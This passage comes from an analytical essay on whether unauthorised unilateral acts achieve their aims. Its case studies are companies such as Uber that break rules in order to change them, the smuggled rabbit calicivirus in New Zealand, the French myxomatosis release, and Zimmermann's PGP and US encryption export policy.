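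This reply greatly narrows the range of acts that the argument from users covers. It does not explain every success, because some unauthorised acts have won acceptance even though they clearly harmed some people. The ride-hailing company Uber took business from taxi owners who had paid large sums for their licences, and those owners fought it hard. When the people who benefit are numerous and easy to organise, they can outweigh those who are harmed. An actor with neither willing users nor a powerful constituency has to win acceptance in other ways.

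### Bans that cost too much or achieve nothing

A technology is harder to ban once people depend on it, because officials then have to take away a treatment or destroy a crop in public. In the late 1990s, while a court order was blocking the approval of herbicide-resistant soya in Brazil, farmers smuggled it in from Argentina. They planted so much that the government legalised the sale of the 2003 harvest and passed a permanent law in 2005. In India, officials discovered in 2001 that farmers in Gujarat had planted thousands of hectares of unapproved insect-resistant cotton. The government approved the technology in March 2002, though in a rival company's varieties.

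A ban can also be pointless because it is too hard to enforce. Instructions for building a homemade insulin system are online, and patients pass second-hand pumps to one another. Even a regulator willing to be unpopular would have struggled to get rid of these systems. The same is true of seed that farmers can save and replant, and of anything else that people can copy faster than inspectors can find it.

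High costs and futility help the actor in somewhat different ways. When a ban would be too costly, the government is under pressure to change the law, because tolerating open lawbreaking by many voters is embarrassing. When a ban would merely be futile, the government can leave it in place and enforce it against whoever it catches. The actor then achieves the direct aim but not the legal one, which is enough only for people who wanted only the physical result.

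### Forcing a decision

When any answer to a question would make enemies, an authority can put it off for years as long as nobody acts. Once somebody does, people will take further silence as consent, so the authority has to license the activity, prohibit it or at least explain what it intends to do.

Johnson's biography of Edwards describes a British establishment that, with few exceptions, would not seriously debate the ethics of IVF until Louise Brown was born. The government set up a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock in 1982. It reported in 1984, and Parliament passed a law based on its findings in 1990, twelve years after Brown's birth. The delay helped the practitioners, because clinics were treating patients throughout and the number of families with an interest in the outcome kept growing.

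IVF had a very different reception in the Australian state of Victoria, where the government opened an inquiry in March 1982. Within months, the inquiry's interim report found IVF acceptable in principle and recommended legislation. The team at Monash University then announced the first use of a donated egg, which drew heavy public criticism. The state's premier and attorney general asked the team to stop such work until the inquiry had dealt with the legal issues. The team moved the work from a state hospital to a private one and continued.

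The government was dismayed and pressed the inquiry to finish quickly. The resulting 1984 law limited treatment to married couples and restricted embryo research, and some leading researchers left the state. Johnson also blames rivalry between Melbourne's two IVF clinics, the combative manner of the medical teams, and an unusual alliance of Catholic and feminist opponents. The haste mattered too, because it left little time to educate legislators or build alliances, as supporters in Britain were able to do.

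Edwards and Steptoe went ahead after they were refused funds by a body that had no plans to reconsider. The Monash team ignored an explicit request to wait, made while an inquiry was still under way and leaning in the team's favor. There was no deadlock to break in Victoria, and the team's defiance mainly gave officials a reason to doubt that researchers could regulate themselves. Forcing a decision makes most sense when the alternative is indefinite delay, though even then the actor can't control what the authority decides.

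### Companies that break rules in order to change them

Some companies use these methods deliberately. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) studies businesses for which changing the law is a significant part of the plan, including Uber, Airbnb and Tesla. Many of these firms try to become "too big to ban" before regulators react, and then mobilize their customers politically. When Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered Uber to stop operating, the company sent its users the contact details of the official responsible, and hundreds of angry e-mails arrived within days. Uber also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department to stop interfering with its drivers. Uber received a temporary permit some weeks later.

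Pollman and Barry give the most developed account of when unauthorised action succeeds, and several of their conditions concern a business's users. The business must be able to add users quickly, as a software company can but an advertising agency cannot. It must be in frequent contact with them, and it helps to know where they live so that it can direct each one to the right legislator. The users must also care enough to act. Support from affluent people matters greatly, since research on American policy finds that laws rarely change, and do so most often when high earners want them to. Sympathetic stories from people of modest means also help. Airbnb's advertisements against a proposed limit on short rentals in San Francisco featured residents who were supporting elderly parents or paying for childcare, and voters rejected the limit by ten points.

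The remaining conditions concern the law. A company can treat a modest fine as a cost of doing business, but the prospect of prison for its executives is a serious deterrent. Some American states make it a crime to transfer money without a licence, and payment companies have been more careful there. Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, launched four tiny satellites from India in January 2018 after the Federal Communications Commission refused permission because the satellites might be too small to track. The Commission fined it $900,000 that December, and in October 2019 licensed it to operate 150 satellites.

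Local and state rules are easier to change than national ones. Campaigns cost less, and a company can choose where to fight first and can withstand losing in some places. Portland resisted Uber in 2014, so the company started operating in neighbouring towns and used their example to put pressure on the city. Elected officials also respond more to crowds of users than judges do. Napster, which let people share music files, and Aereo, which streamed broadcast television, had keen customers, but both faced national copyright law in federal court and went bankrupt.

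Exceptions include the makers of video recorders, who won at the Supreme Court in 1984, and the delivery company Federal Express, which got Congress to deregulate air cargo in 1977, about a year after it began lobbying hard. But Federal Express needed its largest competitor to change sides and a sympathetic regulator to be in office, neither of which it could have arranged.

Other scholars see more value in rule-breaking by such companies. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) argues that it offers overlooked opportunities for democratic feedback. This is partly right, since officials do learn from it what people want badly enough to use. They learn much less about people who are harmed and have no easy way to complain. Pollman and Barry warn that the companies will pursue their own interests when these conflict with the public's.

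Two features of this research limit how far it applies to people with a cause. Pollman and Barry chose well-known companies, and firms that regulators close in their first month rarely become well known. Companies also need less than campaigners do to succeed. A firm can make money if the authorities credibly promise not to enforce a rule, but someone who wants the law itself changed, or wants other people to be free to do the same thing openly, would still be far from that goal.

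The conditions do make the optimistic view specific enough to test. Patients with homemade insulin systems had no money for lobbyists and faced a national regulator, but they were in constant contact with one another, cared intensely about the outcome and ran little risk of prison. An actor who has only a handful of users and could be imprisoned under a national ban has almost none of the advantages that helped Uber or the patients.

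## Rabbit viruses in France and New Zealand: does an act that cannot be undone secure its goal?

Officials can forbid a virus circulating in wild rabbits, but they may be unable to remove it, because it reproduces and spreads on its own. People who think unilateral action wins acceptance expect officials to legalise the virus eventually. A sceptic would answer that the actor wanted fewer rabbits, and that a virus can persist indefinitely while killing fewer and fewer of them. An actor who cannot withdraw the virus also cannot correct a badly planned release.

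Long before 1997, New Zealand had evidence that an irreversible act can fail to achieve its goal. From 1884 onwards, people imported thousands of ferrets, stoats and weasels to prey on rabbits, according to New Zealand Geographic's *A virus to cure a plague*. The animals are still in the country. Many went into the bush and ate native birds and lizards, while rabbits stayed so common that exporters shipped more than 63 million skins between 1895 and 1900.

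Many releases never become permanent. The Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment counted at least 321 species that people had introduced to New Zealand since 1874 to control pests and weeds or to disperse dung. Only 75 of the biological control species had established themselves. In 1952, the year Armand-Delille released the myxoma virus in France, the virus also reached New Zealand, but it died out because no insect there could carry it between rabbits, according to *Biological control*, an entry in Te Ara, the country's official encyclopedia. Earlier attempts to introduce it in Europe had failed too. Because the famous releases are the ones that took hold, irreversibility looks easier to achieve than it is.

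### How the New Zealand virus became permanent

In mid-1996, a group applied to import rabbit calicivirus. Its members included farmers, several trusts and some regional councils, the local bodies that monitored rabbit numbers. Peter O'Hara, the deputy director-general of agriculture, refused the application on 2 July 1997. Lockwood Smith, the minister of agriculture, was unhappy with the decision and warned O'Hara that farmers would now probably bring the virus in illegally.

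By then the virus was apparently already in the country. The smugglers had not waited for an answer, though the Commissioner thought the long delay and early signs of a refusal had encouraged them. Nobody has established who they were. *Australia's War against Rabbits* (Effler, 2015), a review of a history of the disease, repeats an allegation that a single farmer brought the virus from Australia.

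Many more people helped spread it. Te Ara attributes the speed of the virus's spread through Central Otago and the Mackenzie Country largely to farmers, who minced the organs of dead rabbits in kitchen blenders and put the result on bait. One of them, Donald Young, told New Zealand Geographic that he had also contaminated bait belonging to the Otago Regional Council. The council's staff unknowingly distributed it over more than 1,000 hectares.

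The ministry confirmed the disease in late August. Government policy was to eradicate it, and police set up roadblocks to search vehicles for rabbit remains. But ministry staff were already saying in private that eradication would be impossible, according to *Rabbit-killing virus released*, in the Otago Daily Times (1997). The chief veterinary officer, Barry O'Neil, thought the disease might still die out as the bait disappeared, if only bait was spreading it.

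The virus became permanent through its supporters' efforts as well as its own biology. Some farmers hid vials of it around their properties "as an insurance policy", so even a successful eradication would probably have been followed by another release. A smuggler without sympathetic neighbours might well have failed to establish it.

Parliament gave way within a year and retroactively legalised the virus, though only in part. The *Biosecurity (Rabbit Calicivirus) Amendment Act 1998*, which became law on 27 March 1998, deemed the virus to have been established in New Zealand since 24 September 1997. That date was about four weeks after the ministry confirmed the outbreak, so the Act did not cover the original import, an offence that carried up to five years in prison. Smith separately offered immunity from prosecution to people who had spread the virus, in exchange for information. The New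 Zealand Association of Scientists protested that criminals should not benefit from their crimes.

The farmers had therefore achieved their probable legal aim, much as Brazil's soya smugglers later did. The government gave up on eradication because the virus's spread could not be reversed, but it went on to let farmers use the virus partly because ministers had sympathised from the start. They had paid for years of research on the virus, and the prime minister, Jim Bolger, said he could understand the offence even if it was wrong. Many farmers believed that the smugglers had spared the government an unpopular decision.

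### The score in 1998, 2008 and 2018

At first, the release seemed to achieve its direct aim. The virus killed more than 70% of rabbits as it spread, according to Landcare Research's *Research critical to virus release*. This was a considerable relief to farmers. One station near Alexandra had been spending $120,000 a year on poisoning and shooting, and 72% of properties in the worst-infested areas had run cash deficits in 1991–92. Donald Young's wife, Sally, said the money they saved went into a new tractor and fertiliser. Bruce Jolly, who farmed about 60 kilometres away, saw native plants he had never seen before.

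A few years later, most farmers who answered a postal survey still thought the introduction had been beneficial (Henning 2003, *Factors influencing the epidemiology of Rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus in New Zealand*). They were using less poison and fewer traps than before, although shooting remained the most common method and only 10% used virus bait. The survey is some evidence that the virus helped farmers, since they paid for rabbit control and could compare their bills, but it is weaker evidence of how many rabbits the virus was killing.

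Henning's fieldwork gave more mixed results. For 37 months he trapped rabbits every week near Himatangi, in the lower North Island, where they were fairly scarce. The virus appeared every year in late summer or autumn, but it killed many rabbits only in the first and third years. The population fell by an estimated 26% in one of those outbreaks and 52% in the other. Over the whole period, predators, especially cats, killed more rabbits than the disease did. Henning concluded that people had overstated both the benefits of the virus and its ecological risks.

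About a decade after the release, results varied greatly by location. Rabbit numbers were still fairly low in parts of the Mackenzie Basin, but in Central Otago, where farmers had been most desperate, rabbits had made what New Zealand Geographic called "a spectacular comeback". Up to 90% of the rabbits in some populations were immune to the virus, and some farmers had gone back to using poison.

Several people blamed the way farmers had spread the virus. Frank Griffin, an immunologist at the University of Otago, had warned when the outbreak began that an uncoordinated release in the wrong season would limit the virus's success. He later said that sunlight had killed the virus on some of the bait, so farmers were in effect vaccinating their rabbits. Jack Craw, biosecurity manager at the Auckland Regional Council, said, "All it did in some cases was confer immunity" (Beston 2005, *Rabbit calicivirus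 'unlikely to affect pets'*).

Henning tested the vaccination theory by giving laboratory rabbits virus that ultraviolet light had inactivated. It did not protect them, whether swallowed or injected, so dead virus on bait probably did little harm to the campaign. The season is a better explanation. Rabbits were beginning to breed when farmers released the virus, and very young rabbits usually survive this strain and are immune afterwards.

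The crude release probably denied farmers some of the first kill and let rabbit numbers recover sooner, but even a careful, well-timed one would have lost much of its effect. Young rabbits are born every year, and some acquire antibodies from their mothers. A harmless relative of the virus, which gives partial protection, was also circulating in New Zealand before 1997. The smuggled virus itself had hardly weakened. In Landcare Research's *Evolution of rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus in New Zealand*, eight strains collected in the wild killed 97% of the domestic rabbits given them.

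Farmers could have made the gain last longer by attacking the surviving rabbits while numbers were low. Peter Preston, who worked on pest control for the regional council, said that a few did, but that many stopped spending money on control and expected the virus to do everything.

By 2018 rabbit control had declined so much that the authorities released a Korean strain called K5. Environment Canterbury, a regional council, had applied for the release on behalf of other councils, two government bodies and high-country farmers. Landcare Research hoped the strain would reduce rabbit numbers by up to 40%, but did not expect another collapse like the first, because most rabbits had already encountered such viruses.

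Admirers of irreversible acts tend to overlook that such an act can use up an opportunity for everyone. A rabbit population can have its first epidemic of a virus only once, and the smugglers took that opportunity from every farmer in the country, including those who would have preferred to wait for autumn and a coordinated plan. It is less clear whether a lawful release would have gone better, since O'Hara had found the applicants' management plan inadequate.

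The smuggled strain may not have remained dominant. In *First Detection and Circulation of RHDV2 in New Zealand*, Hall, Trought and colleagues (2024) traced a different rabbit virus to a single arrival, probably between March and November 2016. Nobody knows how it arrived. The virus kills young rabbits as well as adults and can partly overcome immunity to the older strains. In 2020 it was the only lethal rabbit virus the researchers detected, although they had few samples that year.

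Its arrival also puts a rough limit on what the smugglers achieved. If they had done nothing, and no lawful import or second smuggler had followed, New Zealand would probably still have had a lethal rabbit virus by about 2016. At most, they gave farmers the virus some nineteen years early, and the benefit was already fading in many places after ten. Even so, a station that had been spending $120,000 a year and halved that for ten years would have saved $600,000.

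Rabbits are again a problem in parts of Otago. *Waihola dairy farmers expand battle to control rabbits* (McAvinue, 2026) described a booming population in one farming district and a couple who were adding another method of control. The regional council organised a drop-in session in response to the boom, according to the headline of the Otago Daily Times article *Booming bunny population spurs regional council drop-in session*. These local booms show that the release did not solve the problem permanently, though they do not show that the country has returned to its 1997 situation.

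### Trust in the law and later applications

The Parliamentary Commissioner worried more about whether people would keep obeying biosecurity laws than about rabbits. A country cannot search every traveller for a few drops of virus or a packet of seeds, so these laws depend on people obeying them because they think they are fair. In 1997 many normally law-abiding farmers received and spread an illegal virus with their neighbours' support. The Commissioner feared that such people might in future obey the law only when they expected to be caught breaking it. New legislation made the penalties much heavier, but he doubted this would deter anyone from smuggling something so easy to hide.

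Some of the distrust predated the release. In a 1994 survey that the Commissioner cites, 51% of New Zealanders supported introducing the virus, but many distrusted scientists and the agencies that would decide. The researchers thought that about 60% might eventually reject an official release. Farmers had watched the ministry struggle with the evidence and no longer respected its competence. The smuggling was partly a result of lost trust, so it is hard to tell how much more trust it destroyed. In 1998, the Commissioner asked whether New Zealand's reputation for biosecurity had suffered irrevocable damage, and left the question for a fuller inquiry.

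Later applications for biological control are easier to trace, and they show little sign of backlash. In October 1997, weeks after the outbreak, a ministry official wrote that applicants would bear the risk of a biological control failing. The ministry would approve a new species if it was reasonably sure that the species would harm only its target. Under that policy, doubts about effectiveness would no longer have counted against the rabbit virus. The Commissioner does not say that the smuggling caused the change, and criticism of O'Hara's decision may have been enough to cause it. But officials who wanted to punish the whole field would have been unlikely to relax a test for it. The same month, the conservation minister supported the release of a sawfly against a climbing weed, while admitting that the benefits were "tenuous".

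Rabbit control itself became easier to approve. By 2005 the Auckland Regional Council and nine others had spent $50,000 going through the Environmental Risk Management Authority to import and release the calicivirus officially. Auckland did not consult widely because the virus was already in the country, and only one commercial rabbit breeder had objected. K5 was approved thirteen years later.

The lawful applicants of 1996 might have expected worse, because they wanted what the smugglers wanted and the public could easily have blamed them for the crime. They condemned the release at once and correctly predicted the consequences of some of the farmers' methods. It must also have helped that the feared harm to people and native wildlife did not visibly occur. If the virus had jumped to another species, as some American virologists had warned it might, councils would have had a much harder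 time in 2005.

### A small aim and a continental result

Armand-Delille had a much more modest aim than the New Zealand farmers, though the virus he chose had a far greater effect. He had read how well myxomatosis, the disease the myxoma virus causes, was working in Australia's official programme. He released the virus in June 1952, and within six weeks about 98% of the rabbits on his estate were dead. This achieved his direct aim, and he had no legal aim.

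Within four months somebody found an infected rabbit 50 kilometres away. After a year the disease had killed an estimated 45% of France's wild rabbits and 35% of its domestic ones. Other people then helped spread it, as people later did in New Zealand, and at least one of them took it to Britain deliberately in 1953. Britain's wild rabbit population fell by an estimated 99%, according to *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*. European governments, unlike Australia's, tried hard to stop the disease but failed.

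Whether this was a disaster depended on what people used rabbits for. Scientific American's *The Rabbit Plague* (1954) called the disease a blessing in Australia, where rabbits were pests, and a calamity in Europe, where they were cherished game. French hunters recorded more than 55 million kills in the 1952–53 season and 1.3 million four years later. *More on the Armand-Delille Rabbit Medal* (2009), an article in The E-Sylum, a newsletter for medal collectors, reported that rabbit breeders and furriers reviled Armand-Delille. Farmers and foresters praised him. Time's *Better Without Flopsy* reported that farm incomes in England had risen and that oak saplings were growing where rabbits had prevented them for centuries.

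A French court convicted Armand-Delille in January 1955 and fined him 5,000 francs. But in June 1956 Bernard Dufay, an honorary head of the government's rivers and forests department, presented him with a gold medal that had Armand-Delille's portrait on one side and a dead rabbit on the other.

By his own standard, he had succeeded almost completely within six weeks. The later spread across Europe did nothing for his estate, which had already lost nearly all its rabbits, except perhaps to stop more from moving in from neighbouring land. He had expected the enclosure to do that. The spread also led to his prosecution, which might not have happened if the virus had stayed on the estate. The gains to English farmers and the losses of Spanish hunters were side effects that have no bearing on whether he achieved his goal.

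Those losses were still growing long after his death in 1963. The European rabbit is now endangered in its native range, mainly Spain and Portugal, and *Dynamics of Humoral Immunity to Myxoma and Rabbit Hemorrhagic Disease Viruses* identifies myxomatosis and rabbit hemorrhagic disease as major reasons. The Iberian lynx, which eats little besides rabbits, declined with them. *Outbreak of an Emerging Recombinant of Myxoma Virus ha‐MYXV* describes how a form of the myxoma virus that infects hares emerged in Spain in 2018 and sharply reduced the Iberian hare population. An actor who releases something irreversible to solve a local problem cannot limit the harm to the size of that problem.

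If he had not released the virus in Europe, someone else might have. The Australian results were public, and another person chose to take the virus to Britain. But earlier attempts in Europe had failed, which suggests that a successful release could have taken much longer.

Neither virus could be removed once it had spread, but New Zealand's Parliament legalised one, while a French court punished the man who had released the other. A plausible reason is that the French release deprived hunters and breeders of rabbits they valued, and they knew who was responsible. In New Zealand hardly anyone had a use for wild rabbits, nobody could identify the smugglers, and the minister in charge had wanted the virus anyway.

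## Pretty Good Privacy: did publishing encryption change the law?

Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in June 1991. In January 2000 the United States began to let Americans export strong encryption to almost anyone, and private encryption has stayed legal within the country throughout. Because the program spread and the law then changed as he wanted, PGP looks like better evidence for acting alone than a rabbit virus whose effect wore off. But pressure for the same change also came from software companies, a court case and foreign governments in those years, and several people close to the policy say that PGP hardly affected it.

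### Two days in June 1991

A single non-binding sentence in U.S. *Senate Bill 266* (1991) alarmed Zimmermann. According to the official description, it would encourage companies to design equipment that the police could tap, without changing the wiretap laws. Zimmermann expected a binding measure to follow. "We knew we had to change the facts on the ground," he recalled in a profile carried by the Internet Hall of Fame.

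Zimmermann missed five mortgage payments while finishing the program. On 5 June, as he recounts in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* (2001), he sent it to two friends. One posted it on Peacenet, a network for political activists, and the other put it on bulletin boards around the country and on Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups.

The clause was already failing when PGP appeared. On 7 June, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, announced in *Senate Anti-Encryption Bill Withdrawn* (1991) that a new crime bill had replaced the old one and omitted the encryption language. EFF had met Senator Patrick Leahy's staff that week to argue for its removal. PGP had been public for about two days, so it can hardly have been the reason. A 1990s editorial, *Liason's editorial about PGP*, nevertheless suggested that the bill failed partly because Zimmermann had shown that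 the government could not control such software. Zimmermann himself did not claim this, and in *Author's preface to the book* (1995) he credits an outcry from civil liberties groups.

He was wrong about the clause but had some grounds for his view of where policy was heading. In 1992 a classified FBI report argued for banning any encryption that the police could not decrypt in real time.

### What the program did, and why nobody could recall it

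With older forms of encryption, two people had to agree on a secret key before they could write to each other, and anyone who intercepted the key could read everything. PGP used a method called RSA, which three professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had invented in 1977. RSA gives each person two keys. Anyone can use the public key to lock a message, but only the matching secret key will unlock it, so people can safely print their public keys in a phone book.

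In a toy example, the recipient multiplies the primes 3 and 11 to get 33 and publishes (33, 3) as the public key. To send the number 4, the sender raises it to the power of 3 to get 64, divides by 33 and transmits the remainder, 31. The recipient's secret key is 7. Raising 31 to the power of 7 and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. The secret key works because 3 × 7 = 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the secret key. PGP's stronger keys used primes of a hundred digits or more, which the computers of 1991 could not recover from their product. Because RSA is slow, PGP used it only to send a fresh key for a faster, conventional cipher, which encrypted the message itself.

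The conventional cipher in the first version, which Zimmermann had designed himself, was not secure. But he had released the source code, the human-readable instructions from which a program is built, so other programmers could replace it. According to Garfinkel's *My Secret Life with Phil Zimmermann*, an international group took about a year to do so. PGP 2.0 came out in September 1992 with a well-regarded cipher called IDEA.

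By then PGP could not be withdrawn, because everyone who had downloaded it had a complete copy and could make more that worked just as well. Zimmermann had asked for the Usenet posting to be labeled "US only", mistakenly believing that the label controlled where the network sent it. The label was only advice to readers.

### The patent, the investigation and the book

PGP's first serious opponent was a company, RSA Data Security, which held the exclusive licence to MIT's American patent on RSA. Its president, Jim Bidzos, had refused Zimmermann a free licence. Wired's *Pretty Good Privacy Gets Pretty Legal* (1994) describes how Bidzos pressed universities and online services such as CompuServe to remove the program. He also agreed not to sue if Zimmermann stopped distributing it. The volunteers then released the second version in the Netherlands, where the patent did not apply, and copies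 soon leaked back into the United States.

MIT staff settled the dispute in 1994 by rebuilding PGP around a free toolkit that RSA Data Security had released with a licence for non-commercial use. Bidzos accepted this after MIT agreed that the new version would produce messages that older, infringing copies could not read. Americans could then use PGP legally, less than three years after its first release. This would not have happened without Zimmermann, but it was a private settlement and did not change the export law.

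In February 1993, customs agents told Zimmermann that they were coming to interview him about the program's spread abroad. Exporting encryption without a licence was a crime, and prosecutors could argue that posting it on the internet counted as exporting it. A grand jury in San Jose investigated for three years. Zimmermann hired good lawyers and, by his own account, gave about 1,500 press interviews, all of which led to sympathetic coverage. He thinks the investigation made PGP more popular.

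On 11 January 1996 prosecutors dropped the case against Zimmermann and declined to say why. In *News Release*, his lawyer Dubois (1996) suggested two possible reasons. Zimmermann may have broken no law, or the government may have feared that a judge would rule that an internet posting was not an export, or would strike down the export law. Dubois also warned readers that exporting encryption was still illegal and that they would probably be prosecuted for it. Because no court ruled on what Zimmermann had done, the case gave no legal protection to others who did the same.

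While still under investigation, Zimmermann found a way to make the law look absurd. The engineer Phil Karn had asked the State Department whether he could export a textbook containing encryption code. Officials said yes, but refused to let him export the same code on a floppy disk. Zimmermann therefore persuaded MIT Press to print all of PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could read. In January 1995, the publisher asked the State Department to confirm that the book was exempt, got no answer, and shipped copies to Europe anyway. "It's quite another thing to go after MIT," the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie remarked in Reason's *When Encryption Was a Crime*.

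Zimmermann (2023) adds that volunteers in Europe needed about 1,000 hours to correct the scanning errors in a later, longer edition. His engineers then printed error-correcting software as another book, which cut the work to about 30 hours. People in intelligence agencies later told him that this had convinced them they had lost. That is second-hand evidence from an interested party, but the book certainly exposed a distinction that was hard to defend.

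### What the government changed in 1996 and 2000

The 1996 change in export rules was not a victory, though it can look like one. In November President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of ordinary controlled goods. A White House memorandum (1996) cited encryption's growing civilian use and the importance of the market to the American economy. The detailed rule, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), let companies export products with 56-bit keys, up from the usual limit of 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an eavesdropper would have about 65,000 times as many to try.

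The offer lasted only two years, and companies had to commit to products that would let the government recover the plain text. It did not help PGP, whose 128-bit cipher was far over the limit. The rule confirmed that printed source code was exempt, but the same code on a disk remained controlled, and the government reserved the option of restricting books that a scanner could read.

The 2000 change was much larger. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed exports of encryption of any strength to individuals and companies outside seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. Most products needed a technical review first, but anyone could post freely available source code on the internet without one, after e-mailing the government a copy or the address where it could be found. Zimmermann's friends had done much the same in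 1991 without notifying the government.

### Who changed the government's mind

Between those two rules, the administration's main plan, key escrow, had collapsed. From 1993 the government promoted the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while federal agencies kept a spare key to every chip for use with a court order. Later versions of the plan let private firms hold the spare keys.

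Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, examined why the government gave up on key escrow in about 1997. They asked 55 people who had been involved for an interview, and 11 agreed, including officials, lobbyists and campaigners. Most of the 11 gave the main credit to the software industry. Microsoft and RSA Data Security argued that foreign customers would never buy products to which Washington held the keys. To support this, the industry could cite a trade association's 1993 count of 143 foreign encryption products, against 133 American ones. In 1997 the European Commission rejected key escrow and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to support it, so every country was unlikely to adopt the same system.

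The interviewees rated PGP's influence very low. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, called it "background noise", and Dorothy Denning, who advised the FBI, said it had "no impact at all". Stewart Baker, formerly the top lawyer at the National Security Agency (NSA), said the agency expected small developers to make mistakes it could exploit and was much more worried about large companies. Richard George of the NSA, the only interviewee who clearly disagreed about industry's role, credited court rulings and public anger about privacy.

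Eleven people are a small sample, and officials may prefer to remember being persuaded by business rather than outmanoeuvred by a programmer. Still, Bidzos and the campaigners had no such motive, and they mostly agreed with the officials. Bidzos had done more than anyone to suppress PGP, but he later lobbied Clinton in person for the legal change that Zimmermann wanted.

In 2021 Zimmermann wrote that PGP had started the whole dispute. Two years later he called it "part of that battle" and listed other causes: lawsuits, bills in Congress, pressure from nearly every company in Silicon Valley, and the Democrats' need to win California in the 2000 election. The later account fits the other evidence much better.

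Jarvis and Martin explain the end of key escrow, but export controls lasted more than two years longer. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999), officials announcing the new export policy that September stressed foreign competition and a year of talks with industry. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, denied that companies had forced the change and said that the Pentagon had written the first draft. His denial is harder to believe because he also denied that the change was a relaxation.

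CIOL, a technology news site, reported at the time that the administration was trying to pre-empt events that would have doomed the controls anyway, including a court defeat in May and several bills in Congress. In *Decoding the Crypto Policy Change*, McCullagh (1999) doubted that any of the usual explanations was enough on its own. Opponents in the Senate could have blocked a bill, Clinton had threatened a veto, and technology executives cared more about other issues.

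The government lost in court to Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had written a small encryption program. He asked for permission to publish it, went several years without a usable answer, and sued in 1995 with EFF's support. A federal judge in California ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her decision in May 1999.

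McConnell told Jarvis and Martin that such cases never came up in the policy papers on key escrow, but the key escrow policy had ended before Bernstein won his appeal. By September 1999 the government had lost in a court whose rulings covered Silicon Valley. Two weeks after the announcement, Chief Judge Hug (1999) ordered the ruling withdrawn so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government issued its new rules before the rehearing, and the appeals court sent the case back to the lower court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Bernstein kept challenging the remaining controls and lost in 2003.

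The exemption for free source code looks like a response to this lawsuit, because companies selling finished products had less need of it and officials had not mentioned it in September. In a 2026 memoir quoted in The New Oil's *Book Review*, Bernstein's lawyer, Cindy Cohn, writes that strong encryption spread "thanks in part to the work we did". If the exemption was a response to the lawsuit, Bernstein, who had asked for permission first, did more than Zimmermann to bring about the part of the law closest to what Zimmermann did.

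### Crediting one act among several causes

Asking what would have happened without a particular cause can mislead when two causes would each have been enough. If industry lobbying and the courts would each have ended the controls by 2000 on their own, then removing either one changes nothing, and neither appears to have mattered. For a smaller influence such as PGP, it makes more sense to ask whether the lobbying or the court cases depended on anything it supplied.

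PGP helped both a little. The trade association's 1993 study noted that people could already get PGP on the internet, which supported the companies' claim that export controls were futile. The study's argument would have held without PGP, since at least 48 of the foreign products used DES, a well-known American cipher. Zimmermann also gave evidence in Bernstein's case that the State Department had never answered MIT Press. The criminal investigation gave the privacy groups a respectable person to rally behind when most people had never heard of encryption. Baker thought that those groups could not have beaten the government alone but were formidable in combination with Silicon Valley. Nobody has measured how much of the groups' strength came from PGP.

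If Zimmermann had not published PGP, the 1991 clause would still have disappeared the same week. Key escrow would probably still have failed around 1997, and the export rules would probably have changed within about a year of when they did.

Without PGP, the largest difference would have been in who had strong encryption during the 1990s. A commercial program using RSA had existed since 1986. A week before releasing PGP, Zimmermann discovered that several large companies were backing a rival standard for encrypted e-mail, and he briefly considered giving up. But the rival used 56-bit keys, which he thought too weak to stop a major intelligence agency, and few people had adopted it by 1994. Someone else would presumably have released a strong free program eventually, but a delay of even two or three years would have mattered to people using PGP in dangerous places.

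### How close he came to each goal

Zimmermann achieved his direct aim of putting strong encryption in public hands, though only from PGP's second version onwards and with a lot of help from volunteers. The legal aim was also met, because Americans kept the right to use encryption and gained the right to export it, but PGP contributed only modestly to this.

It is harder to judge whether PGP advanced Zimmermann's wider cause. In a 1996 court statement, he said that Amnesty International used PGP and that the program protected witnesses to human rights abuses in Guatemala, Burma and the Balkans. In 2021 he said it had also helped 8,000 civilians escape danger during the Kosovo conflict. These accounts are difficult to check because they come from him or from people who wrote to thank him, some of whom had to remain anonymous. If even a few are accurate, PGP did what he most wanted it to do.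 Criminals also used it. Baker said in 1994 that the only use known to law enforcement was by a man hiding evidence of child abuse.

PGP never became popular with ordinary people, most of whom still send e-mail that their provider can read. Mitch Kapor, a co-founder of EFF, told Jarvis and Martin that only a technical expert could use PGP. The software company Symantec later bought it and all but ended the consumer version.

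Private messaging changed when companies made encryption automatic. WhatsApp adopted the Signal protocol, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, and by Zimmermann's figure this brought such encryption to 2 billion people. PGP influenced the protocol partly through its faults. The Signal protocol drew on a design published in 2004 by three cryptographers, whose paper was subtitled "Why Not To Use PGP". They objected that anyone who stole a PGP user's secret key could read years of old messages, so they used keys that expired quickly. The companies that put encryption into mass-market software needed the right to publish it, but not PGP itself. The civil liberties activist John Gilmore told Reason that the campaigners of the 1990s won that right but did not get encryption into mass-market software.

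Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that the NSA had spent the previous decade secretly weakening encryption products and standards. Jarvis and Martin think the agency may have turned to covert methods because it had lost the public argument. If so, the legal victory protected privacy less than it appeared to.

The public argument has since resumed. In 2020 the United States and six other governments urged companies not to use encryption that locks out the police. In early 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, and Apple withdrew the feature from British customers rather than comply. American officials announced that August that Britain had backed down, but newspapers soon reported a second order, limited to British users. Those users still lacked the feature at the start of 2026. In the European Union, national governments dropped compulsory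 scanning of private messages from a proposed child-protection law in November 2025, and negotiations with the European Parliament continued into 2026. Meanwhile, the European Commission was working on a plan for police access to encrypted data.

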